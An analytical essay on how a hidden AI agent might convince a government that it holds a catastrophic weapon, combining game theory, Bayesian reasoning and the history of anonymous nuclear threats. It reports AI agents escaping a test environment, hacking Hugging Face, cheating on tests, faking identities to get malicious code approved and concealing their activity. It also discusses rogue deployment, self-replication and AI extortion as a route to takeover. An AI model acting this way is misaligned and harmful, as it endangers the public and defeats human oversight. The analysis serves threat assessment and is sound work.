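# How a hidden AI agent could prove catastrophic capability to a target

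## The problem of proving a threat while staying hidden

Someone making a coercive threat demands something and says that harm will follow if the target refuses. For the threat to work, the target (a government, company or person) has to think the harm is likely enough to be worth avoiding. When a state threatens mass harm, other states usually know roughly what weapons it has and who commands them. An AI agent (a program, built on a large language model, that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a command line) could in principle make such a threat while hidden on computers that its developer doesn't know about. It would then have to convince the target that it can do what it says, but much of the evidence that would convince the target would also help the target find it or prepare a defence.

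In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher how AI systems that had escaped their developers' control could take power from humans. In Shulman's account, the AIs first subvert the servers they run on while their overseers keep receiving reassuring reports. The AIs then have enormous cognitive resources, but anyone with a bomb can still destroy the servers. They need some form of hard power before they have robots and factories, and Shulman thinks bioweapons are the likeliest candidate because they depend least on heavy equipment such as centrifuges and uranium mines. An AI that could kill most humans would be on equal terms with the superpowers in mutually assured destruction. Shulman asks whether a government would still destroy the server farms once the AI "has demonstrated" that it can kill most of that government's citizens.

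Patel objected that a government might prefer even that loss to handing all power to an AI. Shulman answered that the choice would be less clear to the leaders making it, who would be weighing certain death now against an AI's promises of good treatment, which might be true but which they could not check. He claimed only that this gives the AI an initial bargaining position strong enough to hold off many countermeasures, and that negotiating with a nuclear power differs from dealing with a rogue citizen.

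That may well be right about a power whose weapon everyone accepts as real, but Shulman does not explain how the AI would convince them. Patel comes closest when he half-jokingly suggests a biological agent that turns everybody blue, but Shulman discusses it as a way to reward those who surrender, which leaves the question of proof unanswered. Shulman's scenario is also easier than it might be, because the government knows the addresses of the server farms where the AI runs and only the weapon is hidden. If the agent were hidden too, the target would have only the agent's claim and no one to inspect.

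### What the target has to believe

"The threat is real" bundles together five separate claims:

1. The capability exists.
2. It works at the stated scale.
3. This sender controls it.
4. It would survive whatever the target does in response.
5. The sender would use it if the target refused.

An agent can prove that it knows how to obtain a weapon or access to a system without proving that it has either. Shulman treats designing an organism and producing it as two steps. An agent that sends a target correct and original biology has shown that it knows biology, which should surprise nobody in late 2026, but the target has learned very little about whether the organism exists. The gap is narrower with computer systems, though knowing of a flaw in a product is still different from having access to a particular company's network.

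A sender who proves it can cause harm on a small scale still needs separate evidence that it can do so on a large scale. The Soviet Union had anthrax but, as Shulman told Patel, still had to work on munitions that could deliver it over large areas. The programme employed about 50,000 people.

A real event can make a false claim look true, so it is easy to overlook whether the claimant controlled the event. In November 2026 technical failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in technology suspected a superintelligence, but also said he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation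 agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. If a message from an "AI" had claimed credit that week, the disruption would have been real and well timed, but it would not have proved the claim.

Even a real attack by an AI agent doesn't prove who is giving the orders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that runs on other people's hijacked AI models. The security firm Symantec captured the agent's instructions by setting up a decoy AI service. The agent's design allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, but it still had human operators, who used the hijacked models partly to stay anonymous. A target that received a threat from such a system would therefore be dealing with the people operating it.

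It matters that the capability survives disclosure because the target will respond, perhaps by patching the software, stockpiling a treatment or raiding a building. If the response removes the capability, the sender has little to bargain with.

The threat is real only if all five claims are true, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole threat has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A one-in-three chance of mass death would alarm any government, and a far smaller chance might too, so a sender can gain from bluffing. The target's best response also depends on which claim it doubts. A government that believes in the weapon but doubts that it would survive a raid has a reason to move fast. If it doubts only that the sender would carry out the threat, it may refuse and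 wait.

### Capability and resolve

Four of the five claims concern capability, the power to carry out the harm. The other concerns resolve, the willingness to carry it out if the target refuses. The two need different evidence. Capability exists at the moment of the threat, so in principle somebody could inspect it, through a sample, a device or a server log, for example. Resolve concerns a choice the sender has not yet made, so the target has to infer it from what the sender would lose by acting, what it would lose by backing down and how it has behaved before. Even perfect proof of capability does not establish resolve. A country can believe that a nuclear-armed neighbour could destroy its capital and still refuse that neighbour's demands over fishing rights.

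A target would find it unusually hard to judge an AI's resolve. Shulman argues that mutual destruction may deter a rogue AI less than it deters a government. Developers constantly create and destroy individual copies of a model in training, so goals that survive the process probably do not centre on any one copy's survival. If some copies survived, along with the equipment to rebuild an industrial economy, the AI could accept a war that killed everyone else.

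A little evidence now bears on the first half of that argument. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that individual agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. One of them stalled, then apparently let the others talk it into an experiment that would make it fail individually. However, these agents gave up success on a test, which is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a war.

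Shulman himself acknowledges a limit to the second half of the argument. With present technology, the equipment to rebuild would have to be very large, and the AI would first have to invent anything more compact. Until then, an AI that killed most humans would also lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories. A target could reasonably believe that it held a pathogen and still doubt that the AI would release it.

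*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper written at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment. It warns that a powerful AI outside human control may do none of this, and that the standard signals between adversaries may mean nothing to it. This is a good reason not to judge an AI's resolve as one would judge a general's, but the argument seems too strong for extortion. An agent that makes a demand has shown that it prefers one response to another, so the target has something to withhold.

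A state with a known location can prove all five claims much more easily. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and, as Generous and colleagues note, expects to finish it in 2031. Foreign governments can check eleven years of budgets and shipyard work for themselves. Once at sea, the submarine can hide without weakening the threat, because everyone already knows that it exists and who owns it. Launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics would tie an attack to the state behind it. Other governments can judge the state's resolve from its record in past crises, the allies watching it and the population it could lose.

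A hidden agent can't point to any of this, and it may not be a stable party to a bargain. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that set up the swarm's secret message board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. Roughly 700 agents eventually joined the attack. If one member of such a group made a promise or a threat, it would be hard to say whether the others were bound by it.

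### How far hidden agents already exist

The nonprofit evaluator METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

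The motive was fairly mundane. Agents routinely deceived their users or overstepped their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to seem to have finished them, and extra computing power helps with that. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

It is much easier for an agent to start operating in secret than to stay hidden. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin explained that an agent trying to stay hidden for weeks has to get many things right in a row, and that one mistake can undo all of it. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, estimated that a real one would get caught within days, or at most weeks. The best models there did little better than chance at telling good plans for evading oversight from bad ones. They were strongest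 where they could try something, get clear feedback and try again. An extortionist would have few such chances, because it gets perhaps one or two attempts to convince a government, and the government has good reason to hide how worried it is.

Those findings date from the spring, and events over the summer made some of them out of date. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. Axios reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got out of their test environment. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they spent two months hacking through several systems, undetected, before they reached Hugging Face.

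Two months is well beyond Rein's estimate, though he was judging a different company. METR's central finding held up better. Nobody had been looking for the swarm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, and by 21 July it had traced its own part in the breach and announced it, according to IBTimes UK. The swarm stayed hidden while no one was searching, and that kind of concealment would give little protection to a sender that means to announce itself to a government.

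Other incidents that summer fit the same pattern. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that only the Hugging Face agents broke out; in the other cases testers had connected the models to the internet, by mistake or on purpose. Each incident still took at least several days to detect, and some took months. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to get malicious code approved, and after someone flagged the code it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The published accounts describe agents hacking, cheating and covering up, but not making demands.

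*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) sorts rogue AI events into types. AIs have broken into systems and out of confinement. Full escape and infiltration by an AI insider were still hypothetical at the time, though Sourbut thought both might be near.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports one series of laboratory tests in which models had to copy themselves by hacking, completing every step from start to finish. Within 12 months, success rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Anthropic has also looked at whether a model could run outside data centres. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, describes researchers running a mid-sized model across 15 cheap television boxes at only 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. In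 a separate trial, a larger model was used to spread a smaller one, and it installed AI software on all eight of a set of deliberately accessible virtual devices in four runs out of five. Nobody has yet shown a small model spreading by itself.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation of the swarm, said that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. This is an informed impression, and there is no scale for measuring it. For anyone who has to assess a threat, it may matter more that the investigators had too much material to read and relied on AI models to analyse it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. A target that uses an AI to assess a threatening message could have the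 same problem.

### A pathogen, a foothold and a physical weapon

How hard the five claims are to prove depends on what the sender says it has. Shulman's example is a pathogen, where the gap between knowing how to make the weapon and having it is widest, partly because a target cannot test a living organism remotely. Generous and colleagues list biological weapons with long latencies among the attacks whose origin investigators might never establish. If no one can trace an outbreak, the sender will also struggle to prove that it was responsible.

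A foothold is unauthorised access to a computer system, such as a power company's network, that the intruder can use later. Of the three, it is the closest to what agents have already done, and an agent can send evidence of it through the same channel as the threat. Its weak points are its scale and whether it would survive discovery. The swarm ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, IBTimes UK reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An agent that claimed to have such a botnet in December 2026 would be claiming far more than any breach on record has achieved, and defenders would start closing its access as soon as they knew where to look.

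The third case is a physical weapon such as a nuclear device, which an agent without a body could build or hold only through people or machines acting for it. The economist Thomas Schelling thought about the human version of this problem for decades. In a 1984 essay, excerpted in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, he reasoned that any organisation disciplined enough to build a bomb would also think carefully about how to use the influence it conferred, and that the threat might prove as "diplomatically unwieldy as it is enormous". By 2005 he was more definite, writing in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Terrorists with nuclear weapons* (2005) that terrorists with a device could demonstrate possession without detonating it, and that this would give them "something of the status of a nation".

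Shulman's AI has to take the same step, and Schelling believed it was possible, though he never saw anyone try. In the 2010s, in a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, he remarked that no terrorist organisation was known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, and that he thought "we'd know by now".

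## What theory says about claims, signals and bluffs

Schelling remarked that we would know by now if terrorists had a nuclear weapon. He was assuming that a group with a bomb would want others to know and would find a way to convince them. Economists and political scientists have worked out a good deal about when that assumption holds. Their models are mostly about states, managers and salesmen, but they involve the same problem the target faces, which is that somebody else knows the facts and would gain by exaggerating them.

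### Claims that cost nothing

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why a bare claim should not change anyone's mind. In his model, state A must decide how much disputed territory to seize without knowing how willing state B is to fight. B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A took less land whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined whether or not it meant to fight, so A would learn nothing from the announcement. Fearon shows that A seizes the same amount whatever B announces, and that war is exactly as likely as if B could not speak.

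Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a claim that a bluffer can make as easily as an honest sender. An email announcing that a pathogen is ready for release is cheap talk, however alarming it sounds.

Even an honest warning may not be believed if a bluffer would give the same one. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning turned out to be true, but Fearon finds that such warnings did little to change German leaders' beliefs. They knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

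Fearon allows for exceptions. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may have a reputation worth protecting, and in some kinds of bargaining, talk can show that a party is ready to negotiate seriously. Neither exception helps much when an anonymous agent makes its first threat, because the agent has no reputation to lose and its readiness to negotiate is not evidence that it has a weapon.

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it is so costly that a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad or making public promises that their voters would punish them for breaking. How much a signal reveals depends on the difference in cost between an honest sender and a bluffer. An agent that spent a million stolen dollars on publicising its threat would prove that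 it had the money, but not that it could carry out the threat.

Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a study of American security commitments, credits Schelling with the idea that states can make threats credible by tying their own hands, so that backing down becomes impossible or very damaging. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes this from sinking costs, where a state pays up front, for example by mobilising an army. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon finds it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models seems plausible but does not apply in every real case.

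Both methods would be awkward for a hidden agent. To tie its hands, it needs an audience that could punish it for backing down, and nobody can punish an agent they can't find. It could sink costs, but the target would have to see what was spent and know who spent it. Most of these signals are also better evidence of resolve than of capability. The obvious way to prove a capability is to do something that only its holder could do, but the demonstration may show the target how to stop it.

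Japan could not convince Russia of its military strength before the two went to war in 1904. Its chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved in the previous decade. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win. Fearon concludes that states sometimes fight because they have no other believable way to show their strength.

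### What silence reveals

Russia took the lack of proof to mean weakness. That inference would have been right under certain conditions, which come from the economics of selling.

In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has facts about his product that the buyer can check. He can withhold any of them, but he can't lie about them. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If nobody disclosed anything, the buyer would assume 50, so every salesman with a product above 50 would prove it. The buyer would then know that the silent salesmen's products were between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. That would give everyone above 25 a reason to disclose, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom acknowledges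 that Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument.

Milgrom points out that his result needs a buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of facts random and impossible to check, but left that to others. A government would rely on the same assumption if it concluded that a sender who offers no proof must be bluffing, because one who really had the weapon would prove it.

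Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts. He argued that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast. Some silent managers have nothing to report, so investors can't assume the worst about all of them. A manager with a bad forecast can therefore stay silent and pass for one who has none, so the unravelling stops before managers with the worst forecasts disclose.

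The target of a threat doesn't know whether the sender has the weapon, or whether a sender who had it would have any evidence that was safe to show. A real sender with no safe evidence sends the same message as a bluffer. The target therefore can't conclude from a lack of proof that the sender is bluffing, which benefits every bluffer.

A strong sender may also prefer to look weak. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a state that wants to seem strong while it bargains but wants its opponent to underestimate it if war breaks out. Such a state may pretend to be weak during the crisis, so the lack of a costly signal isn't clear evidence of weakness. An agent that thought it might have to carry out its threat would face the same dilemma.

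Unravelling also depends on a buyer who can respond in small steps, as Milgrom's buyer does by purchasing a little more whenever the news is a little better. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that full disclosure can fail when the receiver has only a few options, such as buying or not buying. With only those two options, a salesman whose product is good enough to sell gains nothing by proving that it is excellent.

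*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) works out how much a sender can hold back. In one example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer takes the full package only if expected quality is at least 3/4. The seller makes money only on the full package, so its best strategy is to prove only that quality is above 1/2. Products above 1/2 have an average quality of 3/4, so the buyer accepts. Half of all products then sell as full packages, compared with a quarter if the buyer knew each product's quality. The same market also has an equilibrium in which sellers reveal everything, so the theory doesn't predict how much a particular sender will disclose.

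A government that has to give in or refuse is in much the same position as that buyer. A sender who could prove a great deal may prove only enough to get the answer it wants, so modest evidence doesn't show that it has nothing better. Equally, the government shouldn't picture the most formidable sender who could have produced the evidence. It has to think about everyone who could have sent it, including the weakest. (These models also assume that a sender can prove any true fact for free, which a hidden agent plainly can't.)

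### How far evidence should move the target

Under Bayes' rule, the target multiplies its prior odds that a threat is real by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is a bluff.

Suppose that 1 threat in 350 is real, an illustrative figure loosely based on the count of anonymous nuclear threats. Before seeing any evidence, the target should put the probability that a threat is real at about 0.3 per cent. Suppose the sender then supplies evidence that every real sender could supply but only 1 bluffer in 100 could, so it is 100 times as likely to accompany a real threat as a bluff. Among 350 threats, this evidence would accompany the 1 real threat and about 3.5 of the 349 bluffs. The probability that this threat is real is therefore 1 divided by 4.5, or about 22 per cent.

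That huge change would justify a huge response. But the threat is still probably a bluff, even though, with this evidence, only one bluff in a hundred would fool the target. To reach even odds, the target would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 349.

If bluffs become ten times as common, there are 3,490 of them for each real threat, and about 35 of those come with the same evidence. The probability that a threat with this evidence is real then falls to about 3 per cent, even though the evidence and the number of real weapons haven't changed. AI models could plausibly cause such an increase in bluffs, because they make it easy to write a detailed and technically literate threat.

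They could also weaken the evidence. If 1 bluffer in 10 could supply it, instead of 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio would fall from 100 to 10. With the original number of bluffs, this would lower the probability to about 3 per cent. If both changes happened together, the probability would return to 1 in 350, where it stood before the target saw any evidence.

More evidence helps, but it helps less when the same bluffer could fake all of it. If two pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 100, multiplying the ratios gives 10,000, which would raise the original probability of 0.3 per cent to about 97 per cent. Multiplying is valid only if bluffers who can fake one piece are no more likely than other bluffers to be able to fake the other. Somebody with a capable model who can produce one convincing technical document can probably produce two, in which case the second adds very little.

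A failure to provide evidence also changes the probability. Suppose the target that has reached 22 per cent asks for further proof, which no bluffer could give, and receives none. If 9 in 10 real senders could have answered safely and would have done so, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. If only 1 in 10 could have, it falls only to about 20 per cent. The target therefore needs some idea of how hard it would be for a real sender to comply before it reads anything into a refusal.

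The target also has to be clear about which claim it is updating on. With a pathogen, the same evidence could have a likelihood ratio of 100 for knowledge and close to 1 for possession. These numbers are rough, since nobody has a large set of real catastrophic threats to estimate them from. I would be surprised if any government could tell a ratio of 30 from one of 300.

 The likelihood ratio is most useful as a discipline: it makes an analyst ask how a bluffer would have produced the same thing.

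### Capabilities that perish when revealed

Proving a capability can destroy it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* describes a commercial version, in which releasing information lowers a firm's future earnings. Secret military capabilities can lose all their value when revealed. A technique that disables missiles by exploiting a flaw in them may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy hears about it.

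*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, and doesn't tell anyone in time. The holder of a perishable capability has three unattractive options. If it keeps quiet, it deters nobody. If it claims the capability without giving details, the adversary probably won't believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, the adversary may learn enough to counter it.

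Green and Long think that a state can reveal such a capability without losing much when it has other ways to do the same job and the adversary would be slow to respond. American submarine tracking in the 1960s shows how much the second condition matters, as Long recounts in International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). The United States could follow Soviet ballistic-missile submarines, which gave it a kind of warning of a major war that it could hardly get elsewhere. It kept this capability secret because it expected the Soviets to counter it fairly easily if they learned of it.

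A spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, revealed the capability to the Soviets. They built missiles with much longer ranges and kept their submarines close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew what was wrong with their existing ones. Navy chiefs now testified to Congress about the capability. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that it was too high to climb.

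CANOPY WING was at the other extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s, meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the United States did not signal it to the Soviets, who could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

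The United States tried to show the Soviets what stealth aircraft could do while hiding how they did it. A French source had revealed what Western technology the KGB was looking for, and the United States allegedly used this to feed the Soviets misleading information. Green and Long think the Soviets learned enough to take stealth seriously but not enough to defeat it. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The case is suggestive, but part of the evidence comes from one of the deception's designers, and it's hard to know how much revealing stealth added to deterrence.

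Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later journal article in *Article Review 145*, makes the same distinction in general terms. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance without publishing the missile's technical details. Holmes also notes that appearances can mislead. In the late Cold War, Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships kept better weapons out of sight. He adds that a weapon its owner has never practised with may perform badly or not work at all. A target could reasonably doubt a weapon that had to stay secret, since the sender may not have practised with it.

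A hidden agent with only one route into a power company's network resembles the owner of CANOPY WING. The company could close the route quickly, so giving convincing proof would risk the access. An agent with a hundred independent routes could reveal one and keep the rest, but the target would then have to decide whether the other ninety-nine existed. Stealth aircraft are the more worrying precedent, because the Soviets could see that they worked without learning how to stop them. But the Soviets also knew who owned the aircraft and could see the industry behind them, which gave the United States advantages that a hidden agent lacks.

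Long also argues that revealing a secret capability in a crisis has limited value unless the political gain is permanent. An adversary may back down, fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and reopen the dispute two years later. An extortion target that plays for time is doing the same thing faster.

### Whether a small chance of catastrophe is enough

A simple argument suggests that the sender doesn't need to prove anything, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. If a threat could kill 10 million people and has a 1-in-350 chance of being real, the expected loss from ignoring it is about 29,000 deaths. Most governments would spend a great deal to prevent that. If the threatened harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify giving in, and the same reasoning applies to any probability above zero. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging.

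The argument is right that the target doesn't need to be convinced, since even a 3 per cent chance of mass death is an emergency. Its mistake is to count the whole expected loss as preventable by payment.

Any bluffer can easily make the same argument. A government that paid whenever the expected loss exceeded the demand would pay about 350 times for each real threat, and once people noticed, it would receive many more threats. If bluffs became ten times as common, it would pay about 3,500 times for each real threat. It also could not always satisfy everyone, since one sender may demand that it shut down a laboratory and another that it keep the laboratory open. A sender can also offset a falling probability by threatening more deaths, so the target has good reason to distrust any rule that responds to the size of an unsupported claim.

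The sender also keeps the weapon after being paid, so the value of paying depends on how much it reduces the chance of harm. Suppose a real sender would attack with a probability of 30 per cent if refused, and still 20 per cent if paid, because it might make further demands, change its mind or have an accident. Paying then prevents about 2,900 expected deaths, a tenth of the original figure. If the demand is for money or computing power that would make the sender stronger, paying could even raise the risk.

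A promise to stop after payment is hard to believe, for reasons that Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could act with restraint now and break its word once it was much stronger, so its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Intentions can also change, because governments and the people in them change. This problem is especially bad for an agent that hands its work to successors, as the one behind the swarm's message board did. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where a rival needs only a little more confidence to hold back from war. A target might likewise accept an imperfect promise if every alternative were worse.

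Giving in to threats also encourages more of them. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. In a one-off case, Bob should pay if he thinks she will press it. But if others learn that he pays, paying will cost him more than $1,000, possibly much more. If Alice can predict that he will refuse, she has nothing to gain by threatening him, and pressing the button would only cost her $500.

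Bob could also threaten to retaliate. If he had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and was certain to press it after an attack, attacking would in effect cost her $2,500. A hidden agent largely avoids this threat, because the target can't retaliate against something it can't find. This is probably the best reason for an extortionist to hide, and it makes a policy of refusal more important for the target.

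Refusal has a serious weakness, though, because it works by discouraging threats and does nothing for a target whose attacker wasn't discouraged. A government that had good evidence of a real weapon and faced a modest demand might find it very hard to sacrifice a city to deter later extortionists, and the sender may expect this. When the evidence is weak, the choice is easier, because the government can spend money on investigating the threat, looking for the sender and preparing treatments or backups. These measures reduce the harm if the threat is real and give a bluffer nothing. The expected-loss argument supports them much better than it supports paying.

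### Binding commitments by AI systems

Some of these difficulties would shrink if an agent could bind itself to a course of action and let others verify that it had done so. A sender could then prove that it would attack if refused, and also that it would stop if paid. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways in which advanced AI systems might manage this with one another. (A hash commitment, the cryptographic tool, is something else: it fixes what a document contains and has no hold over what its owner does.)

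The oldest proposal is for AI systems to read each other's source code. This may let two programs cooperate where people could not, because each can base its behaviour on the other's code. However, today's systems are large trained networks that even their developers can't read this way. The essay notes that researchers have mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly can't explain how they produce its behaviour. Even if an agent's code were readable, it might not reveal what the agent had arranged in the outside world before the inspection.

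A hidden agent could send the target a program and claim to be running it, but the target can't check what is running on a computer it can't find. Other proposals use a much more capable arbitrator to judge whether an agent means what it promises, or chains of agents that already trust one another. Both would need a third party that knows the agent well and that a government trusts.

The agent might instead hand the decision to a simple automatic device, which is easier to understand than a mind. The essay's example is a Soviet nuclear control system that sensors alone could presumably trigger. Such a device could make the agent's resolve more credible, but only to a target that knew the device existed and was connected to a real weapon. The agent would therefore still have to prove that it had the weapon, and would now have to prove that it had the device too.

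Better commitment wouldn't necessarily favour the extortionist. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can predict each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. The victim might refuse, and the extortionist, foreseeing this, would make no threat. It is just as plausible that the extortionist commits to attacking and the victim, foreseeing that, gives in. If only one side can predict the other, the side that predicts badly may benefit, because its opponent can see its commitments. A government that had truly decided never to pay might therefore deter an AI that understood it well, even if the government understood nothing about the AI.

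When the target can check the evidence, a sender may gain less than one would expect from committing in advance to a rule for what it reveals. Titova and Zhang compare a sender bound by such a rule with one who is free to choose what to reveal. Both can do equally well when the receiver has two choices and the possible facts vary continuously, but binding can help when the receiver has three. In the example from Shishkin and colleagues, suppose the seller also earns something from a basic product. The seller still gains nothing from a binding rule if the basic product earns half as much as the full package, but does gain if it earns 60 per cent as much. In that case, the ideal rule would have some sellers with excellent products sell only the basic version, whereas without a binding rule they would prove their quality and sell the package.

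Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton come closest to the hidden agent's problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). They study agents that can reveal private information on the condition that the other agent has committed to respond acceptably. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient agreements that private information would otherwise prevent. An agent whose capability would be lost once the target could defend against it would want the target to be able to examine the proof but unable to use it for defence. But a government has no readable program with which to bind itself, and its engineers would almost certainly fix the flaw once they had seen it.

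## How governments have judged anonymous nuclear threats

The United States has the fullest public record of anonymous claims to hold a catastrophic weapon. Cameron Reed, writing up a 2012 talk for the American Physical Society, estimates that there have been about 350 nuclear extortion threats there since 1970. Some senders claimed to have stolen or built a weapon, and others threatened to scatter radioactive material or attack a reactor. Nearly all the threats were hoaxes. The closest to an exception was a 1979 theft of uranium from a fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* called it the only known extortion case involving radioactive material. No public account describes a sender who had a working nuclear bomb.

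The officials who assessed these threats were in much the same position as the target of a hidden agent. They had a message from someone they could not question, and the possible harm was too large to ignore.

### Why the counts differ

Other counts are much lower than Reed's. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) reports that the team evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents in those years and had to deploy for only a dozen. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Richelson's book on the team lists 103 extortion threats between 1970 and 1993.

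Reed's count covers about 19 more years, which explains part of the gap. But a rise from 103 to 350 would require about 13 threats a year after 1993, three times the earlier rate. Fear of terrorism after 2001 may have inspired more hoaxers, or Reed's figure may include kinds of message that Richelson left out. Reed doesn't list the cases, so it's hard to tell.

The figures for deployments are even less consistent. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* says that the team evaluated 110 threats and mobilised for about 30. The Los Angeles Times had earlier reported that the FBI investigated more than 70 threats and that the team responded to 20. "Responding" and "mobilising" could mean anything from putting people on alert to searching a city. Reed mentions "some 30 exercises and deployments" between 1975 and 1994, so some of the 30 mobilisations in press reports may have been drills.

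*The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts 38 nuclear hoaxes between 1970 and 1976. It defines a hoax as a threat from someone who lacks either the capacity or the dedication to carry it out, so a person who had a bomb and no intention of using it would be a hoaxer. The definition makes sense for counting disasters that didn't happen, but it doesn't distinguish a lack of capability from a lack of resolve.

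### Orlando and Boston

In October 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note, typed in red, on a car windscreen. The writer claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" in the city and demanded safe passage out of the country, plus $1 million according to Gizmodo. Reed writes that the science in the note was garbled, but a second, handwritten note included a drawing of the device that an expert judged roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for such threats, and the police had to take it seriously.

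The second note also had a return address, which led police to an abandoned house. Neighbours mentioned a boy who sometimes came by to mow the lawn. The boy was 14, and his handwriting matched the note.

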